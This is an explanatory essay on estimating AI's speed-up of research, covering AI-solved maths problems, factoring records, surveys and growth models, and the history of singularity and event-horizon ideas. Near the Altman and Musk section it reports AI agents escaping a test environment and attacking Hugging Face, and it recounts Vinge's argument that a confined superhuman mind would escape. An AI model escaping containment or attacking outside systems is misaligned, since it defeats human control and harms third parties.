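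People were getting closer to proving local smoothing. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025. The remaining wait may well have been much shorter than 35 years. VP ≠ VNP is harder to judge. The best-known human programme for proving it relied on algebraic geometry, and Fortnow notes that Anthropic's proof uses almost none. The proof combines a variant of a theory by the mathematician Volker Strassen with diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the field. People may have been very far from a proof, or they may have had most of the necessary ideas for years without combining them.

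Earlier human work is also easy to overlook. The complaint *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* points to a passage in an OpenAI manuscript that closely resembles one in a ten-year-old paper the manuscript doesn't cite.

Some problems remained open for some time after models became able to solve them, because few people with a capable model had tried. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in the summer, presented solutions to ten problems that an early version of the company's Astra model had solved. According to a post collected in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, other people then gave one of these problems to two models that were already on sale, and both solved it in an ordinary chat window.

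Neglect can't explain every result, though. The October manuscripts include a proof that Landau-Siegel zeros don't exist, which rules out a strange possible pattern in the primes. Number theorist Andrew Granville told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, that this was what he had really tried to prove. He and others had spent decades on it.

Research that finishes quickly can also involve an enormous amount of work. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on September 1 and used roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost of millions of dollars. If all the agents ran for a week, their combined running time was about 190 years. OpenAI started after hearing rumours that two other prize problems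 had been solved, so it had some reason to think the attempt worthwhile. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related questions with a researcher at Anthropic, and he publicly asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from them.

We hear mostly about the successes. In an August link-blog post, the software engineer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving (Willison, 2026). The October release was better in this respect. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as much, the 4,000 problems used the equivalent of 12,000 hours, or about 51 hours for each of the roughly 234 full solutions. That is still very little computing power for a full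 solution. But the model produced no result on more than 3,600 of the problems, and on those it showed no speed-up over people.

P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, remains open too. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

### A fairer comparison

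Measuring the speed-up properly would require a list of problems fixed in advance, a count of failures and some evidence of how long people take. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, came close. Eleven mathematicians chose ten unpublished problems they had already solved in their own research and gave AI a week to solve them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. An OpenAI model probably solved at least five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) mentions that at least a couple of the ten had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

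If the authors had recorded their hours, the challenge would have yielded a real ratio of human time to AI time, but a biased one. People could solve every problem on the list, so the test could not register a problem that only AI can solve.

Records of human effort on unsolved problems are rare. Aaronson gives one for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the links of least total weight that connect all the points in a network. In November three computer scientists published an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input, and credited its main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the problem for about two years. Her two years don't show how long people would have needed without AI, because she didn't solve the problem and the best earlier algorithm was already extremely close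 to that running time.

We can't know how long people would have taken to solve one particular problem, but for a long list of problems we can use an average rate. The table does this for the October problems. It shows how long people would have needed, at three assumed rates, to solve 234 of the 4,000 problems, not necessarily the same ones.

| Share of the open problems that people solve in a year | Human-only time for 234 solutions |
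|---|---|
| 0.2% | 30 years |
| 1% | 6 years |
| 5% | 14 months |

If the middle row were right and the model had taken a month, the multiplier would be about 72. That is a huge speed-up, though far below 2,000, and it applies only to that month. The model went through problems that had built up over decades and solved the ones it could. Later passes would presumably solve far fewer until someone built a better model. We could call 72 the new speed of mathematics only if we saw new solutions keep coming at that rate.

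We should be able to estimate the true rate for people, at least for the years before AI, by counting how many problems on an old list of open problems they solved each year. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a list that would suit the AI side of the comparison. Epoch AI sorted its open problems by importance with the help of mathematicians, which matters because solving 20 minor problems may be worth less than solving one major one.

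After 2026 the human rate will be much harder to observe. Quanta quotes the mathematician Bryce Kerr, who asks AI to explain the main ideas of a new proof, then tries to fill in the details unaided and goes back to the AI only when stuck. It also quotes a report from a meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard, who suggest that departments might accept applications for jobs and promotions "without any mention of future research plans".

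### When is a problem finished?

The time to a mathematical result can be measured to its proof or to the point where people understand it, much as the time to a medicine can be measured to the discovery of the molecule or to its use in patients. Henry Yuen, an expert on quantum computing, complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that one of OpenAI's papers spends pages on routine material and then introduces its main idea deep in the text without comment. He writes that the Lean proof gives him no understanding. OpenAI seems to accept some of this, since it now describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

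The gap between proving a result and understanding it can close quickly. Within about a month of the Landau-Siegel proof, mathematicians had posted a series of simpler versions, most of them produced with the help of AI, including a three-page one by Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge. When a result attracts this much interest, mathematicians seem to understand it within weeks of the proof. But OpenAI released results on 372 problems in one day, and there aren't enough number theorists to do the same for all of them.

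For some purposes that doesn't matter, because another AI can build on a correct theorem whether or not any person understands it. But if the aim is human understanding, reading has become the slow step, as human review of code has become at Anthropic.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

The RSA encryption system relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Researchers test that difficulty on a public set of challenge numbers, and from 2020 until September 2026 the largest one factored was 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3 with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19 with Claude.

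After more than six years without a record, two in 16 days looks like a spectacular acceleration. The best known algorithm for such numbers, the number field sieve, allows a check, because its running time for a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, an 896-bit number takes nearly seven times as much computing as an 829-bit one. If computing gets cheaper by a factor of 1.35 a year, the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse give, a dollar bought about seven times as much computing in September 2026 as in early 2020. Cheaper hardware alone could therefore account for the increase.

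The older records support the same conclusion. The record rose from 768 bits at the end of 2009 to 829 in early 2020, or about six bits a year. At that rate, it would have reached 862 bits in 2025 and 896 in 2031. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but by this estimate the first of the new records came slightly late and the second four or five years early.

The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, but they didn't discover a better way to factor numbers. Their users ran the software on machines that would otherwise have stood idle. Skilled programmers could presumably have done the same, perhaps in months, if they had thought it worth their time and had that much spare hardware. To isolate AI's contribution, one would have to time such a team on the same task, with the same software and machines. The result would be a task speed for adapting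 software, and we would learn little from it about how fast cryptography is advancing.

### Hours saved by working scientists

Most scientists don't work on problems whose answers a computer can check. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and they reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week.

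For someone who works 40 hours a week, this means the week's output would have taken about 47 hours without AI, an uplift of 47/40, or about 1.18. For someone who works 50 hours, the uplift is 1.14. If every researcher in a field had an uplift of 1.18 and λ were 0.75, the field would speed up by about 13%, and a century of progress would take 88 years.

Even 13% may be too high. The developers in METR's study misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, and an error half that size would eliminate the gain here. The scientists may also spend the saved hours on less valuable work. But the figure may also be too low, because hours saved don't measure improvements in quality. A scientist who uses AI to find a flaw in an experiment before running it might report saving an hour when it actually saved a year.

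About 41% of the scientists in the survey said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. These answers are more informative about where research time goes than the survey's other finding. A laboratory that used to think of ten testable ideas a month and test all ten might think of 12 with AI. If it can still test only ten, its backlog grows by 24 a year and the number of experiments doesn't change. The laboratory gains only if it gets better at picking which ten to test.

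We would expect the backlog to grow if AI speeds up thinking more than experiments. Testing may also have sped up, but by less than the supply of ideas. For a quarter of the scientists, however, the backlog shrank.

### Laboratory novices and Epoch AI's own work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a controlled trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks.

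This fits the idea that hands-on work is a bottleneck, but it is weak evidence about research today. The models date from mid-2025, and novices may fail at steps that a trained biologist does without thinking. The trial was also small. If AI had raised the success rate on a task from 50% to 60%, two equal groups of this size would have shown a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

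Epoch AI tested much newer models on tasks from its own research, and published the results in November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against the employee standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

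GPT-6.2 Astra is the same model that supplied the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm. The contrast makes more sense given that algorithms are easier to check than reports. Someone who proposes an algorithm can try hundreds of ideas and keep the one that works, because a proof either holds or doesn't. There is no such test for whether a report has picked out the right finding, so a model that is right half the time needs an expert to sort its good work from its bad. Epoch AI also found that the models rated their own output above better human work, so they can't yet do that sorting reliably themselves.

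The time a model saves depends on how long its draft takes to fix, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that the model does 82% of the job. If fixing a report takes an employee as long as writing one, the draft saves no time. If fixing it takes a fifth as long, the employee becomes five times as fast at that task. Epoch AI's scores don't show which case is closer to the truth.

### Why it doesn't show in the economy

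If AI were greatly speeding up research, the effect might appear in economic statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

The figure is almost no evidence of how fast research is moving. Suppose that new technology normally raises productivity by 1.25% a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse use, and that AI has made all research 13% faster. Once the extra discoveries had spread through the economy, productivity growth would rise to 1.41% a year. That increase of 0.16 percentage points is smaller than ordinary swings in the economy, so nobody could detect it from a year or two of data.

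The discoveries also take years to spread. A drug candidate that a laboratory found in 2026 would reach patients around 2037 at the usual pace, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP may never raise output per hour. Output per hour can also change for reasons unrelated to research, such as companies laying off their least productive workers or using AI to answer customers' emails. Even a tenfold speed-up that began in October 2026 would not show up in the third-quarter figure.

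Counting papers avoids some of the delay but introduces a worse problem, because AI has made papers easy to produce. OpenAI produced 722 manuscripts about 372 problems in a single release, and anyone with a good model can now write a plausible paper in an afternoon. The number of papers had stopped tracking breakthroughs before AI could write papers, and it will probably track breakthroughs even less now. Patents have to pass an examiner, but most applications stay secret for 18 months, so the inventions of autumn 2026 will not begin to appear in the public record until the spring of 2028.

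## The event horizon: where the idea came from and what it means

Patents filed in 2026 will be a useful measure in 2028 only if patents still relate to research as they used to. Calculations of how much AI will speed up research rest on similar assumptions, because economists estimate quantities such as λ from past data. Some writers argue that AI will take technology beyond a point where the past is no guide at all. They often call that point an event horizon, a term from black hole physics.

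A black hole's event horizon is the boundary inside which gravity is so strong that nothing can get out, not even light, so an observer outside never receives a signal from inside. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole can cross the boundary without noticing anything. The singularity is at the centre, where the equations of general relativity give infinite answers and stop being usable. In the simplest kind of black hole, a traveller who crosses the horizon will reach the singularity whatever they do.

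### Three meanings

Writers on technology use the two terms almost interchangeably, and they have taken three separate ideas from them:

- A point of no return is a moment after which nobody can stop or reverse a development, just as nothing can leave a black hole.
- A limit to prediction is a moment that people living before it can't see past, just as an outside observer can't see past the horizon.
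- A limit to historical comparison is a moment after which past trends and ratios stop applying, much as general relativity stops working at the singularity.

Each of these can occur without the others. Publishing the files needed to run an AI model is a point of no return, because the company can't recall every copy. But people can predict fairly well what users will do with the model, because companies have published many models before. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next spring, but rainfall records give the odds, and a wet day is soon over. Sputnik, launched in October 1957, was the first satellite, so engineers had no earlier ones to compare it with. They could still calculate from Newton's laws how long it would take to circle the Earth, and it fell back after three months.

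Which meaning is used affects whether anyone can estimate when the cure that was 50 years away will arrive. Passing a point of no return wouldn't change the calculation. A limit to historical comparison would undermine any estimate that depends on past values of λ, though other methods might still work. Only a limit to prediction would make the arrival date impossible to estimate.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

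In *John von Neumann*, an obituary, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it could not continue. Ulam added no details, and it isn't clear which of them chose the phrase.

In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point around which a function behaves wildly. For example, e^(1/x) has one at x = 0. Its value is about 0.00005 when x is −0.1 and about 22,000 when x is 0.1. Someone who knew only the values for negative x would see the curve fall smoothly towards zero and would probably expect it to stay there.

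On the next page, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were mostly right, but the calamity he expected soon afterwards never came. If Ulam meant "singularity" in the same spirit, he was describing a limit to historical comparison, without reference to superhuman machines.

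In 1965, I. J. Good argued that intelligent machines would design better ones. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought people would probably build it before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but he evidently didn't think the future was unpredictable.

That claim came from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine Omni as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", meaning that people couldn't see past the change. The singularity is at the centre of a black hole, but the event horizon blocks the view, and writers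 have mixed up the two ever since.

Ten years later, Vinge gave the full argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and described its arrival as a point where "our old models must be discarded". That is a limit to historical comparison, but the essay also contains the other two meanings. Vinge expected a runaway "beyond any hope of control", which no government could prevent because a rival would get there first. He also wrote that science-fiction authors who tried to extrapolate technology had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

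Vinge thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century. Taken literally, that is an average speed-up of 10,000 times.

### Why a greater mind might be unpredictable

Vinge argues that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can try out an action in their heads first, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thinks machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as people are from other animals.

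Speed alone would not create an event horizon. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and thought that a strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. He asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The speed-up multiplier suits weakly superhuman minds quite well, but not strongly superhuman ones, because people might not reach their ideas in any number of years.

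In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview from the 1990s, Vinge said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The economist Robin Hanson thought that this claim discouraged people from thinking about the future. Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. Vinge was used to hearing that human-level AI was impossible, but this group objected most often to his claim that the future beyond that point is unknowable.

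Hanson objected to a comparison Vinge liked to make, that people would understand superhuman minds as poorly as goldfish understand people. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. Since people can, someone could explain a greater mind to them at least in general terms. Hanson expected the future to get gradually harder to predict, as it usually does, with no point past which prediction becomes impossible.

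The mathematics of 2026 gives Hanson some support. Mathematicians soon had simpler versions of the Landau-Siegel proof, though mostly with AI's help. But Vinge's claim was about forecasting a discovery, not understanding it afterward, and hardly anyone in 2025 could have described how the proof would go.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if people can know nothing about the world after superintelligence, they have no reason to try to bring superintelligence about in a good way, because they can't tell which way is good. This is a serious problem for Vinge, whose essay urged people to choose the starting conditions with care. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would probably keep its makers' values, and that anyone who knew those values would know a good deal about what it would do.

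The physicist Michael Nielsen objected that prediction doesn't require certainty. A forecaster only has to show that some futures are more likely than others, and physics already rules some out. For example, as far as anyone can tell, no AI will send messages faster than light. Nielsen expected computer science to supply more such limits. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP have since done so, and they apply to any AI, however intelligent.

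In the open discussion that followed, the programmer Hal Finney observed that even a butterfly predicts the one thing about people that matters to it. It treats them as large animals that might be dangerous, and flies away.

In his replies, Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still leaned towards the strong claim, but defended a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be "less knowable" than in the past. He said that by "singularity" he meant a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it, and that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. This definition is close to the idea that historical comparison has a limit, and is much easier to defend than complete unknowability. But in a later interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he again called the world afterwards "intrinsically unknowable to people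 on our side of the singularity".

The words "our side" are important because the limit to prediction may depend on who is predicting. In a message that Hanson posted in *Singularity* (1998), Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see a horizon instead, presumably one that recedes as they approach. He preferred "singularity" because "horizon" sounded too much like earlier changes that people had adapted to, and because he doubted that anyone so altered would still be the same person. If he was right about the receding horizon, forecasters with better AI may be able to predict further ahead than Vinge could in 1993.

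### Yudkowsky's three schools

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
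| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, until AI nears physical limits |

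The core claims fit together, but the strong ones tend to contradict each other. Suppose that computing technology doubles in power every two years and that AI takes over its development in 2030. If that rate continues, computers will be about 24 billion times as powerful in 2099 as in 2030. If each doubling instead takes 76% as long as the one before, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues for AI software, the calculated power becomes infinite in 2038. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, neither figure has any value as a forecast.

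Extending the curve to 2099 assumes that the trend will continue after people stop doing the work that produced it. Believers in an intelligence explosion reject that assumption, but those who calculate its speed still assume that the equation behind the trend, with exponents estimated from human research, will hold. So past trends may stop being a useful guide to the future even if equations fitted to past research remain useful.

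Hanson has used a third kind, comparing the change ahead with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The published text of his essay on the economics of the singularity predicted a break "more dramatic" than either. Hanson found this a bit too bold, and noted that his last draft had said only that the break might be just as dramatic. The difference matters because a change larger than the industrial revolution may have no precedent. Vinge praised the essay for "spectacular insights", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing beyond the horizon can be predicted.

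### Altman and Musk

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the term in a June 2025 blog post called *The Gentle Singularity*. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. He also raised the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month, which would be 10 or 120 times as fast.

The most natural reading of Altman's claim is a point of no return rather than a limit to prediction, since the same post forecast that the transformation would be gradual and that people would come to treat each new ability as routine. But a black hole's event horizon is an odd choice for a claim about the present, because no local measurement can show that someone has crossed it. Whether they have depends on whether a signal sent now could ever escape, which depends partly on what falls in later. Similarly, Altman's claim would be false if governments or companies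 later stopped the takeoff, and nobody could have known in June 2025 that they wouldn't.

In July 2026 Altman went further. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the Relentless podcast, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. A traveller falling into a black hole crosses the horizon before reaching the singularity. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent AI advances. In one of these, AI agents powered by OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

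Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, whereas these agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test is mainly about control, so he too was discussing something like a point of no return. Musk's one sentence could have any of the three meanings.

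Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual version with Kurzweil's, describing Kurzweil's as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. That sounds more like Vinge's view. Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people with computers around 2045, and he could not consistently give the second date if he believed in an absolute limit to prediction.

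Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun in 2026, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has placed humanity "in the foothills" of it. Such statements are hard to check because the speakers don't describe what the world would look like if they were wrong. Altman's remark about research is easier to check. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, a decade's progress takes five years, much longer than the year or month in his remark.

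### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky uses chess to illustrate the strong event-horizon claim. Anyone who could always predict the moves of the computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So a weaker player can't predict all of its moves.

A weaker player can still predict the result. Chess ratings are designed so that a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

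1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99. Now suppose that a spectator guesses each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time, which would be impressive. The chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in a trillion. The same spectator can be almost certain who will win and have practically no chance of predicting how.

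Vinge himself argued that people could not safely confine a mind that thinks a million times as fast as they do, because over years of its own time it would find a way out. He could predict the escape without knowing how it would happen. His inference from unpredictable actions to an unknowable future therefore fails, at least in its general form.

In the chess example, we can predict that the stronger player will win because we know it is trying to. If an AI's goals are unclear, we can't predict from its ability what it will achieve, which is why Bostrom emphasized values so much. Greater skill must also be able to change the result, since a superintelligence would only draw against a careful child at noughts and crosses.

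Chess ratings are based on past games. Before Deep Blue had played anyone, a forecaster would have had to judge its strength from its design. Forecasters are in the same position with superintelligence. They don't have to predict its moves, but they still need some way to measure how much stronger it is.

Comparing the two timelines also requires predicting how long the research will take. A chess rating helps predict who will win, but not whether the game will last 25 moves or 70. Similarly, we could be confident that a superintelligence would eventually find the cure without knowing whether it would take two years or 20. Slow steps such as clinical trials help to set a minimum. To set a maximum, a forecaster would also need to know how many attempts the AI will need, since research has no time limit like the one in a chess game.

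## Which historical comparisons fail and which survive

Forecasts of research speed draw on the past in different ways. Some extend a trend or fit an equation to old data. Others use past progress as a unit of measurement, or compare AI with earlier technologies. Each method depends on something different staying the same, so superintelligence would undermine some of them much more than others.

### Extending a trend

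In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about 2,000 years of world population figures. Growth had been speeding up, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. On that day the world had a little over eight billion people. Growth had slowed because people chose to have fewer children as they grew richer, and the earlier figures contained no sign of that.

A trend continues only while its causes do. Chip density grew steadily for decades, but only because the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so extending the trend meant assuming that the number of researchers would keep growing. Superintelligence would change research effort far more than hiring ever did, so trends that depend on research effort are the least safe to extend. Population trends are safer because they depend on other things. For example, the world can't have more 30-year-olds in 2050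 than it has six-year-olds now, whatever AI does.

Ratios between trends, such as the return to research, are also fragile, because they are reliable only while both trends are steady. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show how two equations can agree about the past and disagree about the future. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, T the computing power used for training and C the capability of the resulting model. The usual assumption is

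C = A × T

In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to exploit them:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. As long as computing power (T) stays ahead of algorithms (A), the two equations give identical results. But suppose T stops at 1,000 while AI researchers raise A from 100 to 100,000. Capability rises a thousandfold under the first equation but only tenfold under the second. If computing power was ahead throughout the past, past data can't show which equation is right.

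### Fitting a growth model

Unlike a trend line, an equation separates the causes of growth, so a forecaster can raise research effort and hold everything else constant. But this assumes that the exponents keep their old values in conditions nobody has observed. US research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, or a little over four doublings, while the conservative case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has 23 doublings in ten years. The assumption matters a lot, because Trammell's logarithmic version of the equation can reduce 280 years of progress to 38.

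Tom Davidson points out in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* that economy-wide models built to explain steady growth typically predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers. Ordinarily, a company can build more machines but not more people. If AI does the work, factories can produce everything that production needs, and higher output pays for more factories.

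Whether growth becomes explosive is sensitive to how output scales with capital. Let K be the stock of capital, including AI, and let output be proportional to K^α. If society invests a fixed share of output and nothing wears out, capital grows at a rate proportional to K^(α−1). The growth rate is constant if α is exactly 1, rises without limit if α is higher, and falls toward zero if α is lower. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that explosive forecasts rest on this "knife-edge".

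That is right about the very long run, but less so about the next few decades. If α is 0.95, the growth rate falls by only 29% while capital grows a thousandfold, so growth could stay very fast for a long time. If α is 0.7, the growth rate falls by 87%. The forecast can therefore hold if α is close to 1, even if it isn't exactly 1. How close α would be depends on how much production still requires land, minerals and people, and economists have only measured economies in which people did most of the work.

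Davidson has another argument for readers who trust none of these models. Growth has sped up greatly over history, for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be rash to assume that growth can't speed up again. Robin Hanson has tried to quantify this argument.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes two million years of world output as three eras, or "modes", of exponential growth. His *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) gives rounder figures.

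| Mode | Doubling time in the paper | Doubling time in the essay | How many times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years | 144 in the paper, 60 in the essay |

The two figures for industry differ because the paper treats the industrial transition as unfinished. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, but that time is falling toward 6.3 years.

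Someone who extended the trend of the farming era would not have predicted industry. Hanson instead looks for a pattern in the jumps between eras. In his essay, he predicts that if the next jump is as large as the last two, the world economy will double every week to a month. (Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by the sizes of those jumps, 60 and 250, gives three months and three weeks. The essay's figure is closer to the paper's, which starts from 6.3 years and gets one to two weeks.) Foraging economies doubled nine times before farming took over, and farming economies doubled seven times before industry did. The industrial economy has already doubled ten times, so by that standard the next mode is overdue. Animal brains doubled in size 16 times before people appeared, and an industrial era that lasted 16 doublings would end around 2075.

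Hanson expects machines that can do human mental work to cause the next jump. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so even a miraculous improvement in mining or transport would matter much less.

Hanson's method uses past breaks with history to forecast another, so it works only if the breaks resemble one another, and there have been two. A forecaster in 1700 who knew about the first and applied the method would have expected a second jump of 250 times, to a doubling time of less than four years. Nine doublings of 900 years each would have put the change after the year 3000. Industry arrived more than a thousand years before that, and its doubling time has so far settled at 15 years. The forecaster would have been badly wrong about the date and the speed, but right that an enormous change was possible, which hardly anyone in 1700 believed.

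Hanson ran a different test, using only data from before 1900. A four-mode version of the model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which Hanson prefers, predicted 22-fold growth. Industrial growth was already well under way by 1900, so neither result shows that the method can predict a new mode.

The forecast also depends heavily on which of these versions is used, even though they fit the full record almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. The four-mode version gives a next doubling time of about three weeks to four years, while the three-mode version gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends*, posted in June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years.

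Most of the data is also guesswork. The series has 54 points for two million years, and the economic historian Brad De Long inferred most of the output figures from population estimates. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run. Both rely on the same 1978 atlas of population history for early periods.

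David Roodman, who has fitted his own model to the past 12,000 years, criticised the approach in the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Hanson gave no formal test of how well the modes fit, and Roodman knows of no simple theory in which growth would come in such bursts. In Roodman's model, growth speeds up continuously:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is output and s is a constant. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output takes 68% as long as the one before, and output becomes infinite on a definite date, much as in von Foerster's curve. But the model predicts the industrial revolution poorly. When fitted to data up to 1700, it gives only about a one in ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. Roodman is therefore open to the idea that growth comes in bursts, and thinks they may all be over.

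Garfinkel suspects that if growth didn't accelerate continuously, the earlier eras had no steady growth rates at all, which would leave no distinct growth modes to count and no jumps between them to measure. The dispute doesn't affect the weaker conclusion that the world economy's growth rate can change by a large factor, because growth is far faster now than in 1700 on anyone's figures. A forecast that gives no chance of another such change is therefore overconfident, but this conclusion doesn't establish how large the next change will be or when it will come.

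### "A century's worth" and the missing scale

People who speak of "a century's worth of progress" assume a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, just as one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale.

The time horizons of Anthropic's models were about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half in March 2025 and 12 hours in March 2026. They grew by 86 minutes in the first year and 630 in the second, so measured in minutes, progress became seven times as fast. Measured in doublings, it slowed by a third, from 4.5 in the first year to three in the second. The measurements don't establish which description is right, only that each model was better than the last. Lewis thinks most measures of AI can support only this kind of ranking.

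The spacing between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index comes largely from an assumption, even though the index looks more like a thermometer. Epoch AI converts benchmark results into capability using an S-shaped curve with the same basic form for every benchmark. On a typical benchmark, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the data about as well but would space the models differently. Benchmark designers also aim new tests at tasks that current models do badly on, so a change in how they write tests can look like a change in the pace of AI progress. Lewis suggests that such a change might explain why both the index and the time horizons seemed to accelerate in 2024.

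The same problem affects METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The finding is about scores, and it isn't clear what it would mean for the models themselves to improve 1.9 times as fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid some of this problem by defining a century of progress as a 3.5-fold rise in productivity, which has a true zero. By that definition, the centuries from 1825 to 1925 and from 1925 to 2025 contain equal progress if productivity grew equally in both. But whether railways, electric light and the germ theory of disease amount to as much progress as antibiotics, computers and spaceflight is a matter of taste.

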